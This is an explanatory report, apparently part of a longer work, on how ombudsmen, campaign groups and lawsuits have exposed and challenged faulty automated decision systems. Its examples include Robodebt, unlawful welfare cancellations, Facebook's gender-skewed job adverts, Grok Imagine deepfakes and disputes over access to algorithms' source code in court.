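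In these cases, independent decisions pointed to the same fault, which gave the department evidence of a pattern. But the tribunal could correct only the debts that people challenged, and the department did not want to apply the tribunal's reasoning to other debts.

The Ombudsman reviewed the scheme again in April 2019 and reported significant progress on the 2017 recommendations. It asked the department to explain more clearly to customers how it used averaged income. Seven months later, the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

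### Which lawsuit ended Robodebt

Accounts differ. Groves credits a class action, in which many people sue together. Albanese (2023), in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement issued as prime minister with other ministers, says the scheme ended in 2020 after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The dates support a more complicated answer:

- In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security law.
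- On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, which it now called "legally insufficient".
- On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a suit brought by one woman, that averaged tax data could not show that she owed a debt. The government had agreed to the court's orders.
- On 29 May 2020 the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging.
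- Later in 2020 the government settled the class action. The Canberra Times puts the settlement at $1.2 billion.

*Amato* was the lawsuit that established the illegality, through a concession rather than a contested judgment. The government had announced the change eight days earlier, so the lawsuit did not end averaging by itself. The Solicitor-General's advice and the prospect of losing in court probably both mattered, but the dates alone don't show how much each contributed. The class action sought compensation for a practice the government had already abandoned. Accounts that date the end of averaging to 2020 may be counting from the refunds.

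The Ombudsman's next inquiry, which began in February 2020, again did not examine whether averaging had been lawful, this time to avoid interfering with the court cases. It found that refunds were slow because the agency, by then renamed Services Australia, had not recorded how it calculated each debt and had to search its files for the averaged ones. One extra field in each record, showing the method used, would have let the agency count and correct the false debts much sooner.

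### Software that ignored a change in the law

Another Australian welfare system operated unlawfully for more than two years because nobody updated it when the law changed. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised jobseekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. After repeated failures, an officer at Services Australia decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the software could cancel the benefit automatically. The person then lost four weeks' income and had to apply again.

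Until April 2022 the law required officials to impose the penalty in these cases. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an officer also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might deserve to keep the payment. The software still cancelled payments as soon as an officer recorded the failure. By 4 July 2024 it had made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people.

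The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, missed the error. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the legal change. Services Australia asked in April 2021 about the change from "must" to "may" and said a meeting about the bill was critically important. The department replied that it did not intend to change any processes, and the matter was dropped. The department later tested the software against its business rules but could not show that anyone had checked the software against the law.

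The people affected had little chance of spotting the fault. They knew their payments had stopped, but to complain about the real error they would have needed to know that the law had changed and that an officer had skipped a step. The letters did not help. *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), another report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that Services Australia did not explain penalty decisions well enough and that information on how to complain was unclear.

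Outside lawyers were the first to notice that the cancellations might be unlawful, and they warned the department in September 2023 while advising it on a separate issue. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024 without a public announcement, and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until 27 November.

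ACOSS (2025), a statement by a council of welfare organisations, says the Ombudsman acted in response to the council's complaint. The Ombudsman received the complaint on 6 December 2024, two days after the head of the department had told the Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations. The complaint may have helped persuade the Ombudsman to investigate, but it did not reveal the fault.

The inquiry was still useful because it publicly confirmed that the cancellations were contrary to law, explained how the mistake had happened and criticised the department for taking ten months to stop the cancellations. The department accepted all the recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025).

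The Ombudsman also collected evidence about who was harmed. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, about 2.9 times their average share (16 per cent) of people using the main employment service over roughly the same period. The software treated everyone the same at the last step, so the gap may have arisen earlier, when private employment services recorded missed appointments and chose whom to penalise. The Ombudsman found that officials overturned these services' decisions at a high rate.

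The agencies were slow to put things right. By 1 December 2025 they had paid 604 people $872,964, or about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman called the process unfair because people had to find old records to support further claims for the government's own error. In its December 2025 budget update the government provided $44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

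The figure of 964 covers only cancellations under one section of the law. The December report also notes concerns about another type of cancellation, citing a Guardian analysis that put the number of people affected by illegal cancellations above 300,000. The department had separately found five software errors in the same system by September 2024, one of which was a side effect of the fixes for two earlier errors.

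### What the successful inquiries did differently

The 2025 inquiry compared what the software did with what the law required. An inquiry in New South Wales did the same for automated garnishee orders, which instruct a bank or employer to hand over a debtor's money. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.5 million in 2017–18. According to IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards*, the state ombudsman found that the agency had used the system unlawfully until March 2019.

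Asking the legal question is not enough. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff asked it in 2017 and answered it correctly, but the department insisted its scheme was lawful and the government wanted to continue it. By the 2025 inquiry, the department involved had already stopped the cancellations and admitted the problem, so that inquiry is weak evidence that an ombudsman will publish a finding that an agency disputes.

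If an ombudsman's report doesn't address whether a system is lawful or accurate, readers should not take the omission as reassurance and should check whether the office excluded the question. A statement that the system's results are accurate means little unless the office compared a sample of them with independent evidence.

Complainants can make these questions harder for the ombudsman to avoid. Someone disputing a calculation can attach payslips and a corrected sum, name the legal rule that the system appears to break, and ask whether the ombudsman has seen legal advice on the automated process itself. A campaign group can gather several such complaints and ask the ombudsman to investigate the system as a whole.

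The table gives the four dates for the two federal cases. The first known complaint to the Ombudsman about the fault in the payment cancellations came after the department had stopped it. The detection delay, measured to the government's first admission, was about four years and seven months for Robodebt. For the cancellations, it was about two years and eight months, counted from the change in the law that made the software unlawful.

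| Case | System in use | First complaint | Official confirmation or concession | Stopped or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | April 2015 (pilot) | By 2016 | 19 November 2019, government announcement; 27 November 2019, court declaration | 19 November 2019; refunds promised 29 May 2020 |
| Automatic payment cancellations | July 2018; unlawful from 8 April 2022 | 6 December 2024, by ACOSS | 4 December 2024, department to Ombudsman; August 2025, Ombudsman's report | 4 July 2024 |

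## Complaints brought by consumer and campaign groups

Operators, privacy regulators and ombudsmen mostly wait for complaints from people who know that something has gone wrong, but some AI failures go unnoticed by the people they affect. If an advertising system shows a pilot's job mainly to men, women who might have applied never see the advert and don't know they have a reason to complain.

Many people who do notice also stay silent. The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman and equality body, surveys workers every year with the International Labour Organization. In the latest survey, described in its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), 14 per cent said they had suffered discrimination while looking for work. Only 4 per cent of those had contacted an association, a lawyer or the Défenseur, or gone to the police or a court.

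A consumer or campaign group can collect reports from many people, run its own tests on the system, and choose which regulator to approach and under which law. A long series of complaints about Facebook's job adverts shows how each of these steps can succeed or fail.

### Testing Facebook's job adverts

This case began with public data rather than with a victim. In April 2019 Global Witness, a campaign organisation, looked up one of Facebook's own job adverts in the company's public advert library. Only 3 per cent of the people who had seen it were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20 per cent of Facebook's UK users.

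Two years later the group ran its own test. It posted adverts for four real jobs, each with a gender-neutral picture. It asked only that Facebook show them to adults in the UK and aim for clicks, which left Facebook's algorithm to choose the audience.

| Job advertised | Who saw the advert |
|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Psychologist | 77% women |
| Pilot | 75% men |

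If equal numbers of men and women use Facebook, a man was 24 times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic advert (96 ÷ 4). Facebook gives every advertiser a breakdown of who saw an advert, so anyone can repeat the test without access to Facebook's code.

The figures show a large difference but not its cause. Facebook might show mechanic adverts to men because more men are mechanics. Researchers at the University of Southern California controlled for this by posting adverts in pairs, The Intercept (2021) reported. The adverts in each pair were for real jobs that needed roughly the same skills, but one employer had a mostly male workforce and the other a mostly female one. Facebook still showed the adverts from male-dominated companies to more men and those from female-dominated companies to more women, which differences in qualifications cannot explain. A group that can afford only a few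 adverts learns more from one such pair than from adverts for two unrelated jobs.

Price is another possible cause. *Algorithmic Bias?*, a field test of a gender-neutral advert for science careers, found that fewer women than men saw it, because other advertisers pay more to reach young women. An algorithm that looks for cheap views will therefore show adverts to more men. But price alone would skew every advert towards men, and some of Global Witness's adverts skewed heavily towards women.

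### Choosing a law and a regulator

In September 2021 Global Witness presented its results to two UK regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces privacy law. Its lawyers took the unusual step of sending the ICO a risk assessment of Global Witness's own plan to advertise jobs on Facebook. An organisation must write such an assessment before it uses personal data in a risky way, and must consult the regulator if it cannot reduce the risks. Global Witness argued that the adverts would probably discriminate and that only Facebook could prevent this. If the ICO had accepted the submission, it would have had to give advice within a fixed time.

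The ICO rejected the route within about ten days. According to the ICO's *Global Witness Facebook Advertising DPIA Briefing Paper* and the emails released with it, the duty to consult applies only before the data are used, and Global Witness had already run its adverts in April. Because it had tested first, the group could not use the only procedure that guaranteed an answer. Officials also told the ICO's press team that the submission was not a complaint, and passed the matter to another team for review.

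The same papers show how much the regulator needed the information. Officials said the ICO had not looked at Facebook's targeting algorithm, and called this a "gap in knowledge". They also checked across the organisation and confirmed that this was the only complaint of any kind they had received on the subject, although tens of millions of people in the UK used the system.

Global Witness then tried other countries and a better legal ground. It ran job adverts in six countries, including the UK again, and found that 91 per cent of the people who saw mechanic adverts were men. On 12 June 2023, Global Witness and two women's rights organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Bureau Clara Wichmann, complained to the French and Dutch equality bodies, according to a release republished by Ekklesia. The groups also complained to both countries' data-protection authorities.

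Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Equality law suited the evidence because statistics can be enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which the company must then rebut. A consumer or campaign group with good outside measurements can therefore win without learning how the algorithm works.

### The Dutch and French decisions

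The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that Meta acknowledged data on users' sex could form part of the algorithm and failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination. The algorithm learns from clicks, so it can pick up a stereotype and strengthen it. The institute told Facebook to revise the system, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA.

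The Défenseur des droits reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. In the French test, women made up 94 per cent of the people who saw an advert for a childcare job, and men made up 85 per cent of those who saw one for a pilot. In their 2023 release, the groups had reported that women made up a quarter of those who saw a French pilot advert, which would put men at 75 per cent. Either the two figures come from different adverts or delivery varies from one run to the next, so a group should run each advert several times and publish every result.

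The Défenseur gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. The Défenseur's decisions are not binding, but if a company ignores a recommendation, the office can order it to act by a set date and then name it in a public report. Until then, a finding can be hard to trace. For example, the office's annual report describes the Facebook decision without naming the company, so searching the report for "Facebook" or "Meta" would miss the passage.

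Global Witness and its French partners said this appeared to be the first decision by a European regulator that a social media platform's algorithm discriminates by gender, but the Dutch ruling had come eight months earlier.

The complaints were right, and regulators acted on them, but the complaints were far from the first warning. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) traces the problem to October 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude people by traits such as sex and race. Facebook took two and a half years to remove that feature. The US government then alleged in a case that the delivery algorithm itself discriminated, whatever the advertiser chose. Meta later settled a US suit over housing adverts and agreed to build a fairer delivery system, but the settlement covered only housing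 and only the United States, according to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023).

The groups exposed a failure in Europe that Meta had good reason to know about. Their complaints turned a published suspicion into an official finding, which took 20 months in the Netherlands and almost 28 in France.

### Following up in court

A group can sometimes also sue when a regulator is slow. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta offered one on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when the user closed them.

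In April 2025 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and three other organisations complained to Ireland's media regulator on behalf of an Irish user. The regulator opened an investigation more than 13 months later, which it said followed an assessment of complaints (EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026)).

Bits of Freedom sued Meta, serving its summons on 8 September 2025 (Bits of Freedom, *Uittreksel voor het centraal register voor collectieve acties*, 2025). On 2 October, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta in preliminary proceedings to make the feed that isn't based on profiling easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it (DLA Piper, *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice*, 2025).

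The court could act quickly partly because anyone with the app could see the fault. Proving a hidden bias in job adverts takes more evidence, and a judge in urgent proceedings may not want to decide such a case. A group has little reason to wait for the regulator when the breach is visible and the rule is clear.

### The right to a reply

British law lets eligible organisations make a *super-complaint* about a feature of a whole market or service, and the regulator must answer within a fixed time. Consumer law has had such a procedure for years. The UK Government's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* introduced a similar one for online safety from 31 December 2025, with complaints going to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

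Only organisations can use the scheme, and the first requirement is that they represent the interests of users of the online services the law regulates. Ofcom assesses each applicant against the criteria and keeps no fixed list of approved groups. Bristows, a law firm, sets out the timetable:

1. Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the organisation is eligible, or 15 if it has accepted the organisation before.
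2. If the complaint also meets the rules on form and content, Ofcom has 90 days to consider it and respond.

The whole process should therefore take at most 120 days, or 105 for a group that Ofcom already knows. Ofcom can pause the time limit while it waits for information it needs from the group. It must publish its response, including its decision and any further action it expects to take, as a minister told Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

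A deadline of 120 days is about a fifth of the time the Dutch ruling took. But Ofcom only has to respond, and it can conclude that no action is needed. The scheme also covers only regulated online services, such as social networks and search engines, so a group could use it over a recommendation algorithm but not over a bank's credit-scoring software. A group should complete its tests before filing, because 90 days leave a regulator little time to collect its own evidence.

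In the United States, a group can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate a company, but the FTC does not have to open an investigation or reply, so the group may wait for months without knowing whether anyone has read its request.

### The warning about Grok's image generator

Groups sent such a letter about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes images and turns them into short videos, and which had a setting called "Spicy". The next day a journalist at The Verge reported that the first time she used Grok Imagine, it produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

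Fifteen organisations tested Grok Imagine on 11 August and filed Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) three days later. They found that the tool did not offer its Spicy setting for photographs that users uploaded, but did make nude videos from images it had generated itself, which could resemble real people. The age check was a pop-up with the year 2000 already filled in. The groups warned that xAI could lift the limit on uploaded photographs at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

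That happened about four months later, when users uploaded ordinary photographs of women and children and had Grok make sexual versions of them, according to The Biggish's *Nonprofits demand federal Grok ban after thousands of nonconsensual deepfakes generated*. Gadget Review, a technology site, reports a peak rate of 6,700 images an hour. It also reports that more than half of about 20,000 Grok images made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children. The limit that the groups had seen in August had evidently been removed or stopped working.

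The groups identified the most important safeguard and correctly predicted what would happen without it. They did not discover an unknown fault, since The Verge had given the first warning and xAI had designed the Spicy setting deliberately. Their August letter went to 145 offices, none of which had to answer: the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, 93 federal prosecutors' offices and the FTC (ConsumerAffairs). California's attorney general opened an investigation after the surge, when the groups were already on their third letter, and nothing suggests that the August letter prompted it.

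The letter itself may have been part of the problem. It alleged seven kinds of possible violation. The groups' own test supported the allegations about nude videos and age checks, but those about xAI's training data rested on what the company had "likely" done. An official with limited time could have acted more easily on a short letter about the tested facts, with recordings attached and one precise request, such as an order to keep the limit on real photographs.

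| Case | System in use | First warning or complaint | Official confirmation | Stopped or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook job adverts | By April 2019 | Group complaints: September 2021 (UK); 12 June 2023 (Netherlands, France) | 18 February 2025 (Netherlands); 10 October 2025 (France) | Meta rejected the French decision |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds | By April 2025 | April 2025 | 2 October 2025, preliminary court order | Court ordered the change on 2 October 2025 |
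| Grok Imagine | 4 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 (press); 14 August 2025 (groups) | Investigation opened in California, early 2026 | Unclear |

### Complaints that ended without a finding

In July 2024, staff of Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, asked the ICO to formally investigate Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts and photographs. The regulator replied in September that it had noted the complaint "to inform our work in this area", according to the group's *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI* (2024). It then closed the matter after "engaging" with Meta, according to the group's *ICO's failure to enforce is putting the public at risk*.

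This was a dispute about whether a known practice was lawful. The ICO neither upheld the complaint nor found it mistaken, so it cannot be counted as either a real or a false alarm. Outcomes like this make the false-alarm rate of group complaints hard to estimate. If regulators investigate the strong complaints and close the rest without a decision, almost every complaint that reaches a decision will look sound. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to take all the complaints one group filed, including those it no longer publicises, and repeat the tests behind them.

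### Publicity and the choice of targets

Critics object that groups choose targets for publicity. The cases here give that objection some support, since all of them concern Meta or a company owned by Elon Musk, and noyb also targets the biggest companies. Global Witness published its submission to the ICO and announced it as a complaint, while officials privately noted that it was not formally one. Groups need donors and press coverage, and a story about Facebook or Taylor Swift attracts more of both than a story about a regional employer's hiring software.

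A test result can be correct even if the group chose a famous company to test. Meta could have rerun Global Witness's adverts, and had every reason to publish the results if they came out differently. Publicity can also get a complaint read. The ICO's briefing paper recommended telling the executive team about the Facebook submission and monitoring the press, and few individual complaints would get that attention. Without the groups, probably nobody would have complained about the job adverts, because the women and men who were not shown them had no way of knowing.

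The objection is stronger when someone uses group complaints to judge which systems are failing. Big consumer platforms are easy to test, because anyone can open an account or buy an advert. Outsiders may be unable to test a welfare agency's risk score or an employer's screening tool, and few readers would recognise the supplier's name. A lack of group complaints about such systems is therefore no evidence that they work.

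A group could correct some of this bias by choosing cases differently. It might rank systems by how many people they affect and how unlikely those people are to notice a harm, then test a few chosen at random from the top of the list. Most of the tests would probably find nothing striking, but if the group published the passes along with the failures, a regulator would learn something about systems that nobody had complained about.

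## Suing over an automated decision and getting evidence about the system

Campaign groups can test a job advert or a chatbot from outside, but they cannot run an insurer's claims software or a welfare agency's fraud detector. A court can order the organisation using such software to hand over its records, internal messages and sometimes the code. The person suing first has to persuade a judge to make that order, and many lawsuits end before anyone has examined the system.

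### From complaint to trial

This section describes the stages of a civil suit in a US federal court. In most other countries, the parties have to disclose less.

A suit opens with a complaint, which sets out the facts and the law that the claimant thinks the defendant broke. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a breach. At this point the claimant has normally seen none of the defendant's files, so the facts have to come from personal experience or outside research.

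*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes two complaints that passed this test. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its hiring software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 the judge decided that the speed and pattern of the rejections made it plausible that software was screening him out unlawfully.

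Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners insured by State Farm, relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders in their lawsuit against the company. In the survey, white policyholders were nearly a third more likely to have a claim processed within a month, and Black policyholders were 39 per cent more likely to have to send extra documents. The judge let the homeowners' main claim go ahead in September 2023. Anyone who suspects an automated decision should keep every message with its timestamp, because the timing may be the only sign that no human read the application.

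If the claim survives, discovery begins. Each side can demand documents and data from the other, send it written questions, and question witnesses under oath. A request must be relevant to the claim and proportionate to the needs of the case, so a demand for everything about the algorithm will probably fail. The claimant needs to know roughly which records exist and who holds them. Sometimes the developer holds them, and a company that is not being sued has stronger protection against such demands.

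The claimant also needs the records to still exist. Canadian immigration officers used a tool called Chinook, which set out applicants' details in spreadsheets that the department deleted every day. The spreadsheets were therefore gone when applicants who were refused a study permit and visa went to court. The court ruled in 2024 that the spreadsheets were unnecessary because they only rearranged information held elsewhere. A claimant's lawyer should write to the operator at the start, listing the records it must keep, including the version of the software that made the decision.

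Operators often object that their code or data are trade secrets. A judge can respond by issuing a protective order, which lets the claimant's lawyers and experts see the material but restricts what they do with it. Most claimants then need an expert who can read the code and, ideally, run it. In one suit over Michigan's unemployment software, the claimants had such an expert, but the court barred the testimony because the claimants had not followed the rules for disclosing expert opinions.

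Expert work can easily cost more than one person's refused claim is worth, so people often try to sue as a group. A judge will approve a class action only if its members share a question that the court can answer for all of them. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that separate decisions by individual managers do not raise such a question. The same algorithm applied to everyone might, so defendants have a strong reason to argue that their employees made the real decisions.

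Many suits settle before trial. Cen and colleagues found that when courts compelled disclosure, clear flaws in a system often led to a settlement. A settlement may change the system, but it ends the search for evidence. The claimants may also have to keep what they found confidential.

### Needing evidence to get evidence

A claimant who asks for evidence has to explain why it is needed, but the explanation often depends on details that only the defendant knows. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof," in which a company demands a justification for releasing evidence while controlling the facts needed to provide one.

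Criminal cases involving DNA software provide the best record of this problem. TrueAllele, made by Cybergenetics, analyses samples that contain several people's DNA. It calculates how much more likely the sample is if the suspect contributed to it than if they did not. Prosecutors present the result, and defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code to check it. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases with disputes over the code, and courts refused to order its release in 21. Courts usually refused under almost every legal test for scientific evidence.

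In a California case, *Chubbs* (2015), the defence expert used patents and published articles to explain TrueAllele's method well. The appeal court treated that understanding as a reason why the defence did not need the code, even though people need to understand a program to say what might be wrong with it.

Reading a published method is not enough to tell whether the programmers implemented it correctly. In June 2016 a federal court in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the release of the code for another DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). Independent reviewers found that the program left some locations in the DNA out of its calculation, which could overstate the evidence of guilt. The documentation did not mention this, and no earlier validation study had found it.

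The FST finding then helped a defendant in New Jersey. In *Pickett* (2021), the appeal court ordered Cybergenetics to release TrueAllele's code under a protective order. The court noted that Cybergenetics or law-enforcement bodies had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that the version used in the case was newer than all of them. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence read the code only at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and no electronic devices. The defence would have needed $3 million of insurance, and a breach would have automatically cost $1 million. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

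All three courts that ordered disclosure heard arguments about errors that outsiders had found in comparable software. Errors found in one released program can therefore help justify the next request, which is a good reason to oppose keeping experts' findings secret. The 21 refusals left defendants unable to find out whether TrueAllele contains a similar error.

Source code is not always the right thing to ask for. Cen and colleagues argue that different kinds of access can often replace one another, so a claimant should start from the suspected fault:

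| Suspected fault | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| A wrong fact about one person | That person's inputs and score |
| Bias against a group | Scores and outcomes for many people, with their group |
| A programming error | The code, in the version that made the decision |
| A rule that conflicts with the law | The operator's written rules, compared with the statute |
| A fault that insiders knew about | Internal tests, error reports and messages |

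Cen and colleagues also propose a three-step test for judges. The judge first asks whether the claimant lacks the evidence to prove the claim and could prove it with the defendant's level of access. If so, the judge compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the alleged harm. The request passes if

requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk

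where the benefit is what the access is worth to the claimant and the risk is what the defendant could lose by granting it. Finally, the defendant may offer a substitute that is just as useful.

Suppose a rejected jobseeker's baseline is permission to run test applications through the software, with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 20, a ratio of 5. Anonymised records of past applicants, with a benefit of 120 and a risk of 20, would pass because their ratio is 6. The full source code, with a benefit of 150 and a risk of 60, would fail because its ratio is 2.5.

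The test's main advantage is that the baseline always passes, so a company cannot refuse every request. But the numbers are guesses, and the defendant knows far more about the risk than the judge does. A company that exaggerates the risk of releasing its code can still defeat a request for it.

Stewart would let people gather some evidence without suing. After an automated refusal, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of the application and see how the score changed. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. Changing only her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer then has to explain why. A company could make the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart adds unannounced inspections by regulators. Courts would not have to approve each request, which avoids the circular problem,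 but the right would need new legislation or a generous reading of existing law.

### Does access to evidence win cases?

Of the 168 disputes in Stewart's survey, 120 were resolved. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Success meant a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator. The one success without access came in California, where officials reversed mass lockouts from unemployment accounts after a public outcry.

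Stewart rejects the conclusion that access raises the chance of success from 9 to 93 per cent, because strong cases may be more likely both to get access and to win. In a made-up example, 100 strong cases would win and 100 weak ones would lose, whatever the evidence. If judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, 90 per cent of cases with access succeed, compared with 10 per cent of those without. These rates are close to Stewart's, even though access does not change the outcome of any case in the example.

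Other kinds of selection could also inflate the success rate of the group with access. Lawyers may drop a suit when the evidence reveals nothing wrong, so it never counts as a loss, and defendants may settle when the evidence looks damaging, even if the claim is weak. But lawyers also turn away people whose cases they cannot prove, which keeps many losing cases out of the no-access group. In this respect, the survey may understate how much a lack of evidence matters.

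The coding has further problems. Stewart classified every case alone and reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, reaching the same judgement about access in 47. This tests Stewart's consistency but not whether a second reader would agree. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations about the system and no access if their allegations stayed general. A case can therefore count as having access partly because it is well founded.

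Stewart's text also treats three losing cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as cases with access, but the case list records no access in them. If the list is right, claimants without access won 1 of 14 cases. The list also records a New York case, *People v. Wakefield*, as a success in which the defence obtained the code of a DNA analysis program, whereas Cen and colleagues report that the court considered it enough to question the program's developer. Resolving these conflicts would barely narrow the gap in success rates, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

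The sample also mixes private lawsuits with enforcement by government agencies, which had access in all 34 of their resolved cases. For someone deciding whether to sue, the more relevant group is the people with the weakest legal backing, who won 17 of 23 cases with access and 1 of 9 without. All six of their losses with access were suits against online platforms, which Section 230, a US law, shields from liability for much of what their users post.

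The survey supports the narrower conclusion that claimants who never get evidence rarely win. Their cases also take longer to resolve. Seventeen of the 28 cases without access to evidence were unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 with access.

### Home care, teachers and unemployment benefits

Lawsuits have stopped or changed several systems run by American public bodies, but they differed in how much they revealed about the software.

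Idaho used a statistical model with weighted factors to set the budget for each disabled person's care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. People whose budgets it cut received no explanation, and they sued in 2012. The court ordered the state to produce the data behind the model, its weights and each person's inputs and results. The publisher of a copyrighted disability assessment that supplied inputs to the model objected to the assessment being used in appeals, and the court ordered a plan that let people see and use the relevant parts.

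The claimants also asked for any tests the state had run of the tool's accuracy and bias. The state had never run any, and its lawyers had advised it to stop any testing or improvement while the case continued. In March 2016 the court ruled the tool unconstitutional and ordered the state to redesign it and test it regularly. The lawsuit revealed the lack of testing, but it may also have delayed testing. A claimant could ask the judge early on to let the operator test and repair its system without treating the repairs as an admission.

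Disabled people in Arkansas also sued after an algorithm cut their home care. Stewart lists this under 2019 as a case where the claimants got full access to the system and the state changed its programme.

*Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) reviews 12 US health-care lawsuits, including the Arkansas and Idaho cases. Courts often stopped state systems faster than private ones, by issuing injunctions that ordered the state to go back to its previous method. Mansi and Riedl also looked at reported harms that had not led to a lawsuit, and found that most of the poorly performing tools designed for doctors disappeared after doctors complained, because the developers needed doctors as users. Patients harmed by an insurer's or a state's software generally had to sue.

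Houston's school district used EVAAS, a program from the company SAS, to rate teachers by the growth in their pupils' test scores. The district used the ratings to decide on bonuses and dismissals, and its governing board aimed to remove 85 per cent of teachers rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued. Its expert saw part of the source code under a protective order, which was far more than any teacher could see, but still could not reproduce the scores.

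The expert could not check a teacher's score because EVAAS calculates all the scores together and compares them with a statewide average. A check would require the test histories of that teacher's pupils and the scores of other teachers across the district and the state. Correcting one error could also change everyone else's rating. The district admitted that it had never verified or audited the scores.

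In 2017 the court ruled that the teachers could proceed with their case because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. It did not order SAS to reveal its secret scoring method, reasoning that the district could stop using a secret method to make such decisions. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, but no one established how many scores were wrong.

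Claims against public bodies can succeed in this way because the US Constitution requires government to give people a fair chance to contest decisions that take away a job or a benefit. The claimant does not have to prove that the software is inaccurate. This makes it easier to stop a bad system, but the court may never learn how often the system fails. Private companies do not have this constitutional duty, so people who sue them usually need proof of discrimination or a broken contract.

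Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in October 2013 to find fraud. It compared claims with employers' records and sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire when something did not match. If they did not reply within ten days or chose certain answers, it labeled them fraudsters. It imposed penalties of up to four times the benefits they had received and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No human took part in these decisions until August 2015.

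The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fraud decisions and found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud, which means MiDAS wrongly accused people in more than 20,000 cases. The 93 per cent figure applies to the decisions reviewed, not to every claim MiDAS processed, and it does not measure how much real fraud the software missed.

The audit, not discovery, produced the error rate. Claimants had begun to sue in 2015, and one group also sued the contractors that built MiDAS, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. They met nearly every obstacle that a defendant can raise:

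- The contractors called the decision rules trade secrets, and the agency said that privacy law protected the claims files. The court rejected both arguments.
- The agency estimated that checking contractors' emails for legally privileged material would cost $1.5 million. The court did not accept the cost as an excuse.
- The agency proposed to open each record on screen, print it and scan the printout. The defendants' lawyers replied that a single database query could export the same data.
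- The agency disclosed that the mailboxes of several contractors' employees were gone. Some had disappeared after it was under orders to keep evidence.

The claimants obtained a list of about 44,000 affected people but settled in 2023 for $180,000, which four of them shared. A separate class action ended in 2024 with $20 million for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. In 2019 an appeal court used the audit's 93 per cent figure as evidence that MiDAS created a high risk of wrongly taking people's money. A claimant who suspects a public system has good reason to ask the state auditor for a review as well as suing, because an auditor can sample thousands of files without having to justify each request.

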